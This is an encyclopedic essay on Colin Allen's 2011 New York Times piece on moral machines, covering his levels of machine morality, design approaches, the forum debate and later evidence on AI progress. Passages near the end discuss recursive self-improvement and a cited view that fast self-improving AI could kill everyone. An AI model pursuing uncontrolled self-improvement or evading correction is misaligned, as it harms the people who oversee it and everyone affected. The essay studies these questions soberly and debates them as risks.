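# Colin Allen's 2011 New York Times essay "The Future of Moral Machines"

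## The essay, its author and the ideas it relies on

*The Future of Moral Machines* is a short essay by the philosopher Colin Allen, which the New York Times published online on 25 December 2011. It concerns machine morality, the project of building computers and robots that take moral considerations into account when they choose what to do. Allen supported the project but thought that no machine of the near future would have a person's moral capacities. Much of the debate that followed was about whether a machine can usefully have some of those capacities without the rest.

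The essay ran in The Stone, a philosophy series in Opinionator, the paper's online commentary section. According to Allen's list of publications, On the Human, a web forum of the National Humanities Center in North Carolina, co-published it the next day. The forum printed only the opening, sent readers to the Times for the rest and invited them back to discuss it with Allen. All quotations from the essay come from that opening, from passages that commenters copied into their replies on the forum, and from one paragraph on Moral Machines (2012), Allen's blog with his co-author Wendell Wallach.

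Allen began by observing that machines increasingly work in the same spaces as people with little human oversight. Some technologists expect growing computing power to carry machines suddenly past human intelligence, an event they call the singularity, and the optimists among them expect the result to be friendly. Allen doubted these predictions, partly because newer sciences of mind and brain had weakened the idea that the mind is a digital computer. But those sciences had also improved computer simulations of intelligent agents, and he expected such simulations to control more and more machines, citing Apple's voice assistant Siri, then two months old. He therefore also disagreed with colleagues who considered moral machines "a kind of joke" because a machine does only what someone tells it to do. He was interested in a "middle space" of "somewhat autonomous, partly ethically-sensitive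 machines", and he wanted philosophers and engineers to work out together what to build there. He thought bans might succeed for some weapons but would not keep increasingly autonomous machines out of homes, eldercare or public places.

### How Allen came to the subject

Allen told his interviewer in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* (2010), "I am not an ethicist!" He was a philosopher of science and of mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition and had taken many postgraduate courses in computer science. He studied at University College London, received his doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1989, and taught at Texas A&M University until 2004. When the essay appeared, he was a professor at Indiana University, where he directed the cognitive science programme. He later moved to the University of Pittsburgh and, in 2023, to the University of California, Santa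 Barbara.

Allen's work on animals bears on the essay. Animals share food and groom one another without an immediate return, and Allen said, "only slightly anthropomorphically", that they build relationships of trust. As far as anyone knows, they do this without reflecting on it, and much ordinary human decency doesn't come from explicit moral reasoning either. Animals therefore gave him ideas about what a machine could do without being a full moral agent. Partial morality will seem stranger to a philosopher who starts from how adult humans deliberate.

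Allen's first paper on machines came about partly by accident. A prominent AI researcher had listed topics on which philosophers could help, including how to make a machine behave ethically. Allen had just been invited to write for an AI journal, so he took the topic to Gary Varner, an ethicist colleague, and with Jason Zinser they published "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent" in 2000. The title plays on Kant's *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics*. They began with the technical question of whether a computer could work out what is required by Kant's ethics or by Bentham's, which ranks actions by the happiness they produce. Bentham's ethics presents an obvious obstacle because the consequences of an action never end, so no program could finish adding them up.

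The three also asked how anyone would know that a machine had succeeded, and considered a Moral Turing Test. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) later described it. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge holds typed conversations and tries to tell the machine from the human. In the moral version, the judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with every identifying clue removed. The machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than chance. The three saw that matching human behavior might be too low a standard. One could add that a machine that behaved noticeably better than people would also fail.

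Wallach, who worked at Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, wrote a series of articles with Allen that led to their book, *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* (2009). They wrote it for a general audience and organized it around three questions: whether the world needs artificial moral agents, whether people want computers making moral decisions, and how engineers and philosophers should design such agents. Most of the book addresses the third. They use "artificial moral agent", or AMA, for any machine that takes moral considerations into account, from quite limited systems to a hypothetical equal of humans. Allen defended the word "artificial" by comparison with artificial sweeteners, which are not sugar. He also thought the word would remind people of their own part in shaping these systems.

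The book's practical premise is that software already makes decisions that harm people and cannot take that harm into account. In the abstract of *Moral machines* (2009), Wallach and Allen call such software "ethically blind". One of their examples is the American blackout of 2003, when control systems at power plants began shutdown procedures that left people almost no time to intervene. To include such systems, they coined the word "(ro)bots", which covers both physical robots and software agents.

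Peter Danielson, a philosopher who had programmed virtuous agents for simulated games, reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He called Allen and Wallach's general framework excellent but disliked this breadth. A power grid can fail faster than a person can react. A program that collects personal data from the web creates no such emergency, so the company running it has no excuse for not paying for human oversight. Using one word for both makes the data collector seem as urgent a case as the grid. The complaint also applies to the essay, which mentions credit card purchases and inventory control in the same paragraph as robots in eldercare. Allen and Wallach had a reason for including so much. In *Consciousness and Ethics* (2011), written with the computer scientist Stan Franklin, they counted as moral any choice in which consideration for its effects on others plays a part.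 By that definition a bank's computer belongs in the discussion as much as a robot does, though that doesn't mean both need the same remedy.

### Three levels of machine morality

The book charts machines on two axes, autonomy, meaning how far a machine operates without direct human control, and ethical sensitivity, meaning how far it can register the morally relevant facts of its situation. Wallach and Allen marked out three regions on the chart, though Allen said they did not intend hard and fast distinctions.

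Operational morality is low on both axes. The designers make the moral choices in advance, and the machine carries them out without assessing anything. This works where the environment is fairly closed and the options are few, because the designers can then foresee most of what will happen. In the forum, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh gave the simple example of a car's speed limiter. Someone decided that driving above a certain speed is unacceptable, and the device enforces that decision in the same way whether the driver is showing off or has a badly injured passenger.

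A machine needs functional morality when its designers can no longer foresee the situations it will face. It must then have some capacity of its own to detect ethically relevant features and adjust its actions to them. For example, a companion robot might recognise anger or sadness in the people around it and reconsider an action that has upset someone. It would be using a morally relevant fact that its designers could not have supplied beforehand. The robot need not feel anything, and it need not always give way, since people are sometimes upset by what is good for them. More formally, Wallach and colleagues call a system functionally moral if it can evaluate whether the courses of action open to it are safe, appropriate and morally or socially acceptable.

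Full moral agency, high on both axes, is the reflective and responsible agency that people usually attribute to adult humans. Allen thought no existing machine had it, so an example has to be imaginary, such as a robot that can do anything a person can and take responsibility for its actions. In the 2010 interview, he said he would be very surprised if his grandchildren or great-grandchildren were not surrounded by robots with the full range of human physical and cognitive abilities. In his closing remarks to the forum, he described human-equivalent AMAs as certainly far-distant and perhaps unachievable. The two statements are just about compatible, but the second is much less confident that such machines will be built.

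The middle region, functional morality, is looser than its definition suggests, because a machine can reach it through either autonomy or sensitivity to ethical values. Wallach and Allen credited an aircraft autopilot with some functional morality because it has considerable autonomy, even though it has little ethical sensitivity. A program that advises doctors on ethical dilemmas but leaves every decision to them would also qualify, with some sensitivity and hardly any autonomy. The autopilot fits the category awkwardly, because it keeps the aircraft within limits that engineers chose, which sounds much more like operational morality. So when Allen claims that functional morality is within reach, it matters a great deal whether he means a machine like the autopilot or one like the robot that notices distress.

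Allen's main worry was that machines were moving quickly along one axis of the chart and barely at all along the other. They were working in more open environments, with more options and less supervision, but only a few research projects were trying to give them any ethical sensitivity.

### Two meanings of autonomy

The chart uses "autonomy" in the engineering sense, which requires only that a machine act without a person approving the decision. Allen and colleagues illustrate this with something that happened to Allen. He drove from Texas to California and did not try to use a particular credit card until he was near the Pacific coast, where a petrol pump refused it. The card company's central computer had detected a purchase almost 2,000 miles from his home, with no purchases in between, and had flagged the account as suspicious without any person approving the decision. Allen telephoned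 the company and explained, and an employee removed the flag.

Philosophers usually mean something far more demanding by "autonomy." For Kant, an autonomous being governs itself by a moral law that its own reason gives it. Scheessele (2018), in *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines*, writes that a Kantian moral agent needs rationality, a capacity to will, and the presupposition of freedom. The card company's computer is not autonomous in this sense, because it has none of the three.

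A fair amount of the disagreement about the essay comes from switching between these meanings of "autonomy". The colleagues who thought moral machines a joke argued that morality exists only for creatures free to choose between right and wrong. This concerns autonomy in Kant's sense, while Allen's premise that machines increasingly act without oversight is about autonomy in the engineer's sense, so both claims can be true. Allen chose to set aside the question of whether machines could be genuinely autonomous, as in the 2006 article, which limits the engineering task to getting them to act "as if they were moral agents". By the end of the forum, he was willing to go further and agree that even human moral agency may not require full Kantian autonomy and free will.

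Danielson objected to the engineering notion too, for a different reason. He argued that if an AMA is defined partly by its independence from human oversight, the definition favours autonomous machines before anyone has asked whether the job needs one.

### Three ways to build a moral machine

The essay also assumes a distinction between design methods that Wallach and colleagues trace to the computer scientist James Gips in 1991 and to the "Prolegomena". A top-down approach starts from explicit principles and turns them into rules for the program. The rules may be as specific as obeying posted speed limits or as abstract as never harming a human being. Anyone can inspect these rules, and the machine's operators can cite them to explain a decision. But it is hard to write rules that apply unambiguously everywhere, and some rules require more information than any machine could gather and process,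 a problem Allen called a "computational black hole".

In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples, or a process modelled on evolution selects for good behaviour. Such a system can handle new situations with limited information, but once it becomes complex, it is often unclear why it did what it did.

Allen favoured a hybrid of the two approaches, and in the 2010 interview he sketched how one might work. Training gives the robot a layer of quick, broadly decent reactions. A second layer reviews the results against principles, often well after the event, and then retrains the reactions or revises the principles. For example, a robot might need a tool that belongs to someone else. A flat rule against borrowing without asking would not work, because borrowing without asking is sometimes acceptable and occasionally obligatory, so the trained layer has to judge the case. If the robot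 later learns that the owner suffered for it, the reviewing layer should change how it reacts next time. Allen admitted that this last step was very hard and that it perhaps took the project into science fiction. In 2022 he still held that neither approach would work alone, as he told Kaspersen and Wallach in *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines?*

### How far the essay travelled

By 6 January 2012 the essay had 129 reader comments at the Times, according to the post on the Moral Machines blog. The forum had 19, including six replies from Allen and a notice closing the discussion. The other twelve came from ten people, among them Coeckelbergh, the moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, an engineer who had run a department for thirty years and an inventor promoting his patent on ethical AI. Allen answered nearly all of them, several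 at length.

The essay also received two short notices elsewhere. ArtsJournal's *Can Machines Become Moral?* described it in two sentences as a call to start thinking about how to program robots not to act immorally. The Kurzweil Library's *The future of moral machines* (2011) appeared three days after the essay on the website of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the singularity. It consists almost entirely of quotation and includes, without comment, Allen's statement that he was sceptical about the singularity.

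## Why Allen rejected both the singularity and the dismissal of machine morality

Allen argued against Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity, against colleagues who thought machines could have nothing to do with morality, and against pessimists who thought moral machines too dangerous to build. His replies vary considerably in strength, and progress in AI since 2011 has made some more convincing and others less so.

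### Faster computers and friendly machines

The argument for the singularity, as Allen described it, begins with the doubling of computing power every 18 months. Its proponents assume that intelligence is fundamentally computational, so a machine with enough computing power could be more intelligent than any person. They conclude that if the doubling continues, machines will cross that threshold soon and suddenly. The optimists among them add that these machines will be essentially friendly to human beings.

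Allen did not dispute the doubling, but he objected to the assumption about intelligence. He thought dynamical systems theory, network science, statistical learning theory, developmental psychobiology and molecular neuroscience had put it in doubt. Dynamical systems theory, for example, describes how the whole state of a system changes over time under many influences at once, which is unlike following a list of instructions. Allen took such work to show that intelligent behaviour depends on the causal details of a body and its surroundings, "at every level, from molecular to social". An older style of AI had tried to do without those details. Its programs applied rules to symbols whose meanings the programmer had fixed, and Allen thought this could not reproduce how flexibly people and animals adapt.

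Earlier in 2011, IBM's Watson computer had beaten two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy*. In *Wise machines?*, Allen and Wallach (2011) used an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter to explain what Watson still lacked. In the example, Watson receives four clues in a row, about Sherlock Holmes's companion, the first head of IBM, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA and a machine built to answer trivia questions. Every answer is "Watson", but Hofstadter suspected that the machine would not notice anything unusual. A programmer could add a detector for repeated answers, but Allen and Wallach thought the machine would still have no interest in the facts it produced.

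This reply to the singularity argument has a gap. The argument requires only that computers can do what minds do, by whatever means, not that the human mind is a computer. Allen had conceded part of this when he wrote that the same sciences were improving computer simulations of intelligent agents. One possible route to superhuman AI is to simulate a human brain in detail and then extend the simulation. The philosopher David Chalmers considered this route, according to *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary of his paper. Such a simulation would copy the brain's causal structure, so Allen's complaint about fixed symbols would not apply to it. Allen could still reply that copying the molecular details, if they matter, will take a very long time, but that concerns how difficult the job is and leaves open whether anyone can do it.

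The case for a singularity can also be made without relying on the doubling of computing power. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The improved machines would then find further improvements and quickly leave human intelligence far behind, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". This requires a machine that is good at AI research, which is a narrower requirement than thinking as people do.

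Art Allen, a forum commenter unrelated to Colin Allen, objected that scepticism alone did not show that the singularity was unlikely. He wrote that AI researchers would adjust their ideas as the sciences of the mind advanced, and that nothing in Colin Allen's list of sciences implied the end of AI. He also thought Colin Allen had neglected the later chapters of Kurzweil's book. People were already extending their intelligence with Wikipedia, Google and Mathematica, and Art Allen expected these resources to become integrated with one another.

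Art Allen was right that a flawed argument for a prediction does not make the prediction false. But Colin Allen had claimed only to be sceptical, and people who predict a sudden and imminent transformation need more evidence than people who doubt it. His position was easier to challenge in *Wise machines?*, where he and Wallach suspected that a singularity, if it came at all, would come "well beyond our lifetimes". They also wrote that no sound argument from first principles could settle whether engineers can give machines the qualities of a wise teacher, so their estimate depended on a guess about how hard the remaining problems were.

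Art Allen also complained that no serious AI researcher he knew of expected advanced machines to be friendly. He thought they would at first be as indifferent to their users as a desktop computer. Colin Allen had attributed the belief only to the optimists, but a reader of his opening could easily miss how many people who took the singularity seriously agreed with him about friendliness. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had treated friendliness as a design problem and tried to describe the goals and mental architecture that would produce it. Two months after the essay, Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, wrote that a guarantee was probably impossible and looked for ways to improve the odds. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, wanted a theory of value that could guide machines through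 an intelligence explosion. These writers had little reason to disagree with Colin Allen that friendly AI would require "considerable scientific progress on a number of fronts".

### Machines that only do what someone tells them

The colleagues who considered moral machines a joke argued that machines do only what someone tells them to do. A robot that robbed a bar would do it only because someone had instructed or built it to. They said that morality is an issue only for creatures that can choose to do wrong, and that people are good only to the extent that they overcome an urge to do something bad. They concluded that a robot cannot be moral or immoral because it has no such urges and makes no such choices, so any praise or blame belongs to the people who built or instructed it.

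Colin Allen set out this view to disagree with it, but not every reader noticed. One reader, Art Allen, accepted the point about the robot but wrote that the professor "falls off the FlapDoodle cliff" in the sentences about people being free to choose their own paths. He then gave up on a reply. In his closing remarks, Colin Allen explained that he had been reporting what people said to him and conceded that he could have made this clearer.

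The colleagues' first premise depends on what "told" means. The card company's programmers told its computer to look for suspicious patterns. Nobody told it to refuse Allen's card at a petrol pump in California, but it did so after finding a pattern the programmers had never considered. Pagallo pointed out in the forum that some machines also learn from their surroundings, so two copies of the same model can behave quite differently after a few days or weeks.

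By 2026 there was a far more striking example. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Nobody could have told Claude the proof, because nobody knew it. Claude still did what its training and Alpöge's requests caused it to do, but "doing what it is told" in that sense does not imply that anyone foresaw or chose the result. The colleagues needed that implication to move all the moral questions back to the designers.

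Their premise about temptation is even less convincing. It implies that a kind person who has never wanted to hurt anyone is not good. Aristotle thought nearly the reverse, that someone who does the right thing gladly is better than someone who has to struggle to do it.

The premise about freedom is harder to refute, but Allen had set that question aside. In a passage of *Moral Machines* that he pasted into the forum, he and Wallach argued that a system that uses moral criteria to rank its options is preferable to one that ignores them. They wrote that dismissing the design problem because the result isn't genuine moral agency would be "shortsighted and dangerous". Even if the colleagues were right about free will, that would not be a reason to abandon the design work.

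This also explains why better simulations worried Allen even though he doubted that the mind is a digital computer. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a simulated driver connected to a real steering wheel does drive a car, and it can run someone over whether or not it really thinks. Allen described such machines as "occupying our cognitive niche", that is, doing things that had previously taken a human mind.

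### Dehumanisation, war and prohibition

Other critics took moral machines seriously and feared them. In the paragraph quoted on Moral Machines, Allen asked whether talk of artificial moral agents might contribute to dehumanisation, reduce human autonomy and lower the barriers to war. The worry is roughly that people who think of machines as moral agents will think less of human beings and hand over decisions they ought to make themselves. Governments may also go to war more readily if they can send robots instead of soldiers. If these changes reinforce one another, they could gradually lead to a dystopia, and a prohibitionist concludes that nobody should explore such machines.

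Allen answered that people had oversold this kind of techno-pessimism for centuries. He wrote that Luddites "have always come to seem quaint, except when they were dangerous."

History supports Allen only modestly. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s because they feared for their livelihoods, and machines did eventually destroy some of their trades. Their fears seem quaint mainly to people who didn't depend on that work. Other technologies turned out well partly because pessimists demanded rules early, so a good outcome doesn't show that the pessimists were wrong.

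Allen's reassurance to the pessimists is also hard to reconcile with his case for moral safeguards. He argued that machines acting without human oversight raise a new problem, one that designers of earlier machines could mostly ignore. If so, the record of those earlier machines, which he used to reassure the pessimists, is a poor guide to the new ones.

Allen was more sympathetic to the fear of dehumanisation in *Wise machines?*, which he wrote with Wallach. There they discussed people who wanted a moratorium on research into human-like machines. Some feared a machine uprising and others feared for the machines' psyches, and Allen and Wallach called both fears "futuristic in the extreme". They thought the fear of dehumanisation was better founded. They observed that most people have heard an employee say that they would like to help but the computer won't let them. They also worried that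 the apparent certainty of a computer's answer would discourage people from thinking for themselves.

The stronger part of Allen's reply is his doubt that a ban could keep such machines out of ordinary life. People want machines to do chores and errands without constant monitoring, and banks and retailers already depended on unsupervised software. If autonomous machines will spread anyway, the practical choice is between machines with some ethical sensitivity and machines with none. He therefore directed philosophers and engineers to the "middle space". His reply works against a general ban, but it is much weaker against a proposal to keep autonomous machines out of one particular job, because a hospital or an army can decline to use a machine that is for sale everywhere else.

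### Allen's later view of machine abilities

In the 2022 interview with Kaspersen and Wallach for the Carnegie Council, Allen recalled that the book had described speech recognition as poor, and said he would not have predicted a mass-market product like Siri so soon afterwards. He remembered the gap as about 18 months, though it was more than two years. He still rarely used Siri because it made so many errors.

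Allen thought that people often hide such errors by adapting to the machine. A friend told him she was amazed that a neural network in a Google game got better at guessing her drawings as she played. The network showed players other people's drawings that it had recognised, and she had begun to draw like them. It was not learning during the game. Allen said that machines remained "fundamentally dumb" and that people did all the adapting.

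Allen complained more specifically that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, rambled and contradicted itself when left running, and could not recognise that it had done so. He thought general intelligence requires staying on a task over long periods, returning to it after interruptions and noticing when an interruption is relevant. He said researchers had no clue yet how to implement this fully.

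Allen's position did not rule out machines that think. Wallach called him "kind of a functionalist", someone who holds that a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, and said that Allen therefore believed people could in principle build moral machines. Allen agreed that he was more optimistic than Wallach, but he was "not a full techno-optimist", because he did not expect anyone to solve the problems quickly.

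Coherence came up again in a 2025 interview with Adam Ford, who hosts a series on science and the future. Ford's timestamped contents for the interview, *Colin Allen – Moral Machines*, include the question of whether AI will stay coherent across much longer stretches of text. Ford summarised another part as "Humans can update beliefs in ways that current LLMs can't" (LLMs are large language models, such as GPT-3 and its successors). The two also discussed the gold-level result of Google's Gemini at the International Mathematical Olympiad and Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target.

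### How the scepticism looks in 2026

Allen's scepticism combined four claims: AI built on fixed symbols is inadequate, the mind is not a digital computer, a singularity is doubtful, and friendly AI needs much more science. These claims are logically independent, and recent evidence bears on each differently.

Allen was largely right about fixed symbols. The leading AI models are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of data, and his list of promising sciences included statistical learning theory. These models do process text as discrete units, but how they represent a word depends on the words around it, so its meaning is not fixed. Monica Anderson, a commenter in the forum, came closer than Allen to describing how such models would arise. She wrote that her company, Syntience, was training a system on raw text, one byte at a time, without telling it that spaces separate words.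 Allen replied that software engineering and peer review would be the best tests of her ideas. Today's models use a different method, but she was right that a system can learn a great deal of language from text alone.

Fixed symbols nevertheless remain important. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes running four computer checks, one of them with an independently written checker, and none found an error. A proof checker applies rigid rules to symbols with fixed meanings, the kind of algorithm Allen considered inadequate for intelligence. Here it verified a proof that a learned system had helped to find. In 2022 Allen had said that the most successful systems often combine symbolic and nonsymbolic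 parts, and gave the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example. The proof fits that remark better than it fits his emphasis on bodies and surroundings, since Claude has no body, although mathematics is probably the activity that needs one least.

The proof weakens the argument Allen based on his claim about the mind. A program on digital computers has helped to solve a problem that defeated mathematicians for more than 160 years, so even if human thought is not computation, we can infer little from that about what computation can achieve. The proof is not much evidence about whether the human mind is a digital computer, because Claude could reach a theorem by a process quite unlike a mathematician's.

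Allen's doubt about the singularity is the part of his position that has held up worst. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that they expected to take people far longer, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Allen described a doubling in computing power, and one could reasonably question its connection to intelligence. That objection doesn't apply to time horizons, because they measure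 the tasks that models complete. His complaint that language models lose track has also quickly become dated.

Good's argument depends on whether AI speeds up AI research. METR examined this inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

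A reader can accept all of METR's conclusions without expecting a singularity. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, an outcome he called "far from inevitable". A shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back even a very large number of automated researchers. The acceleration may also be uneven. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found a clear speed-up on several measures but warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

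Colin Allen was right that no singularity was imminent in 2011. He said in the forum that he was concerned with the next five to ten years, and those years passed without one. It is still reasonable to doubt that one will happen, but "well beyond our lifetimes" now looks far too confident, and Art Allen's complaint that scepticism needs more support has become stronger.

The claim about friendly AI has held up best. Lean can check a proof, but no comparable program can check whether an AI's goals are good for people, so progress on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to this problem. METR also gave models work that requires judgement, according to Newsroom America. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Moral questions are much more like these tasks than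 like theorems. Some of the people who now expect rapid self-improvement are accordingly pessimistic. Mowshowitz thinks it could arrive in less than a year, and that it will probably kill everyone if it comes that fast.

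## Whether machines need a limited morality, and who is responsible for them

Allen's positive argument began with jobs that machines already did. The essay mentioned banks and shops, and in 2010 Allen had also mentioned hospitals that used computers to allocate resources and borders guarded by automatic sentries. Such machines make choices that can hurt people, often without anyone checking those choices. A machine with the full moral capacities of an adult was a distant prospect at best. Allen concluded that designers should aim for functional morality, which would let a machine notice some of what matters ethically and act on it.

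### Why ordinary safety seemed insufficient

People already expect engineers to make products safe, so it is fair to ask what morality would add. Allen and colleagues answered by comparing robots with toasters. A toaster that catches fire isn't to blame, and a robot that does harm in ignorance may not be either, but that is little comfort to whoever gets hurt. The toaster's designers can at least foresee what it will do. Hundreds of engineers in different companies may build the parts of a complex autonomous system, and perhaps none of them fully understands how the finished system will respond to something new. The 2006 article therefore concluded that the machine itself must recognise possible harm and choose its actions accordingly. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach argued that either engineers must build some moral decision-making into autonomous machines or people must stop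 extending them to more and more activities.

Allen did not think that moral disagreement made the project hopeless. He said in the 2010 interview that philosophers concentrate on hard cases and so overlook how much people agree about. A utilitarian, a Kantian, a Christian and a Buddhist all agree that it is wrong to stab the stranger in the next seat on a train, and that people have some moral claim against anyone who harms them. Allen admitted that there is plenty of room to disagree about what counts as a harm and when it is acceptable to cause one. A hospital computer that allocates scarce beds faces these disputed questions rather than the easy ones on which people agree.

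In his closing remarks to the forum, Allen said that he had tried to focus on the next five to ten years. He was confident that no machine in that time would be a full moral agent, or anything people should have "the least qualms about turning off". But he believed that engineers could implement some capacity for moral evaluation, and he noted that the experiment had begun. He illustrated the risk of looking further ahead with a meeting a couple of years earlier, where some applied ethicists had lamented that they were all thinking about human cloning and completely missed the issues raised by implanting many embryos at once until the "octomom" case.

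The argument is weakest where it moves from unforeseen harm to the need for moral machines. If designers cannot foresee everything, someone or something has to deal with the surprises, but a human supervisor could do that. Allen and colleagues accepted that people would have to intervene more if moral machines proved too hard to develop or manage. They also expected moral decision-making to help industry, because companies could then use machines in places that might otherwise seem too risky. But a modest safeguard could then expose more people to a machine than if it had no safeguard.

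### The drunken driver

One of Allen's examples involved a drunken driver and a car that could drive itself. The forum's participants referred to the example without retelling it, so its exact wording is uncertain. Coeckelbergh understood Allen to want a human to take responsibility, and he asked why the car would then need anything beyond operational morality, since a device that stops drunk people from driving would be enough.

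A hypothetical case, not Allen's, shows what a more sensitive car might add. A woman who has been drinking at a remote cabin finds that her friend is having a heart attack, and the ambulance is an hour away. The blocking device keeps the engine from starting. A functionally moral car would take the emergency into account and might offer to drive them slowly towards the ambulance. If the woman insisted on steering, the car could warn her that she would be responsible for the result and record her answer.

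Allen mentioned a "black box" that would record an owner's dealings with an autonomous car, though he expected privacy advocates to object. In the invented case, the recording would prove that the woman accepted responsibility, but she was drunk when she did so, which is why the car did not immediately let her drive. The car would also have to assess whether her story was true. Anyone who wanted to drive home from a bar could invent a dying friend, and this would not work on the simple device, which ignores what drivers say. Sensitivity to circumstances is therefore useful only if the machine can judge them fairly well.

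### Human judgement and false appearances

Coeckelbergh had a more general reason for preferring simple devices. Many philosophers think moral judgement requires abilities robots lack, such as self-consciousness, and he thought morality also requires emotions. If so, people with wisdom and moral sensitivity must stay involved in the decisions. He expected the reply that machines will need functional morality once people delegate more to them. He wrote that people don't have to delegate more, and that doing so might let machines act far beyond anyone's ability to control and evaluate them.

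Allen asked why anyone would insist on supervising functionally moral machines when people already left much cruder ones unsupervised. He conceded that his car example seemed to favour human supervision, since a passenger could provide it. But a driverless delivery van has no passenger, and competition might drive out more expensive supervised systems. This plausibly predicts what companies will do if left alone, but Coeckelbergh was asking what they ought to do. A law requiring supervision would also stop unsupervised systems from undercutting supervised ones.

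Allen's closing remarks did not answer the point about emotion. In 2009, Wallach had listed emotions and consciousness among the faculties that much moral decision-making requires. He still wanted engineers to implement some aspects of it, even if machines could never make true moral decisions. A machine that detects distress can be useful even if it feels nothing, provided people rely on it only for detection.

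Coeckelbergh also worried that people might trust a machine that appears moral and then find that it often acts badly. Allen agreed that machines might mislead people but suspected that this would cause less "chagrin" than Coeckelbergh imagined. He added that even fairly simple machines would not always do worse than people, and cited software for making treatment decisions on behalf of incapacitated patients.

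Allen's own remarks elsewhere support Coeckelbergh. In 2010 he warned about Kismet, a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that responded to people's emotions with facial expressions. If it looked sad when a person looked sad, the person might assume it had more empathy than it did, which would be dangerous if it could not help. In the 2022 Carnegie Council interview, he said that some people had died because they didn't really understand what "self-driving" meant. He suggested that Tesla's customers could practise in a simulator on situations where the software was likely to fail, as pilots do, but he doubted that either the company or the customers would want this. Those drivers had overestimated a car's competence, and people would probably overestimate a machine even more easily if it also seemed to care about them.

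The philosopher John Sullins thought Allen was too cautious about moral agency. He offered three ways to understand a situation in which a robot appears to act morally. People may be fooled by a humanlike body or clever programming. The situation may be partly moral, because the robot lacks something a full moral agent has. Or it may be a real moral situation, however novel, that people must take seriously. Sullins favoured the third and assumed Allen held the second, but Allen replied that he thought he agreed with the third. Allen wrote that functionally moral systems were not full moral agents, but "nevertheless they create real moral situations".

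Sullins and Allen did not completely agree about what makes a robot a moral agent. Sullins argued that free will, consciousness and access to all the relevant information are doubtful requirements, because people may not meet them either. If philosophers relax these requirements, he argued, a robot with enough autonomy that has to make a moral decision on the best available information would be a moral agent. Allen agreed that free will may not be a requirement, and he thought the most mysterious parts of consciousness were too contentious to serve as one. He was also willing to call functionally moral machines artificial moral agents, but he used that term for quite limited systems, so he granted robots less than Sullins did. Being in a real moral situation also does not prove that a robot is a moral agent. A guide dog's mistake at a busy crossing creates a real moral situation, but few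 people would conclude that the dog is a moral agent.

### Criteria for language models

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, avoids this dispute by assuming that large language models have no moral agency. He asks how to tell whether such a model behaves well enough to do work with moral consequences. He argues that earlier criteria, which called for transparency, explanations, predictability, consistency and someone to hold accountable, suit programs with readable rules. A language model's decision depends on billions of numbers, and the explanation it gives may not describe how it reached its answer.

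Brophy therefore proposes ten criteria, most of which concern behaviour that outsiders can observe:

- **Moral concordance:** the model's conduct stays within the range that people could ethically defend.
- **Context sensitivity:** it responds to the morally relevant details of a situation.
- **Normative integrity:** it keeps to its stated values across situations and resists bias.
- **Metaethical awareness:** it acknowledges reasonable moral disagreement.
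- **Systemic resilience:** it continues to behave well under attack or stress.
- **Trustworthiness:** its record on the other criteria justifies relying on it.
- **Corrigibility:** people can correct or retrain it.
- **Partial transparency:** it gives a useful, though incomplete, account of its decisions.
- **Functional autonomy:** it can work without constant oversight and still respect ethical limits.
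- **Moral imagination:** it finds good responses to new problems and can criticise bad norms.

Context sensitivity is close to what Allen meant by functional morality. Much of the rest concerns problems that hardly arose for machines in 2011, such as a stranger taking control of a system by typing instructions to it.

Brophy illustrates the criteria with an imaginary driverless bus controlled by a language model. The bus must, for example, wait longer for a passenger in a wheelchair and tell a playful push from the start of a fight. He put his scenarios to ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he already called "older", and its answers impressed him. He accepts that such a machine would be like an actor who portrays virtue without having any, provided it reliably acts as a virtuous person would. But a good written answer about a fight on a bus is weak evidence of that reliability, because the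 bus would also have to see the fight and carry out the response.

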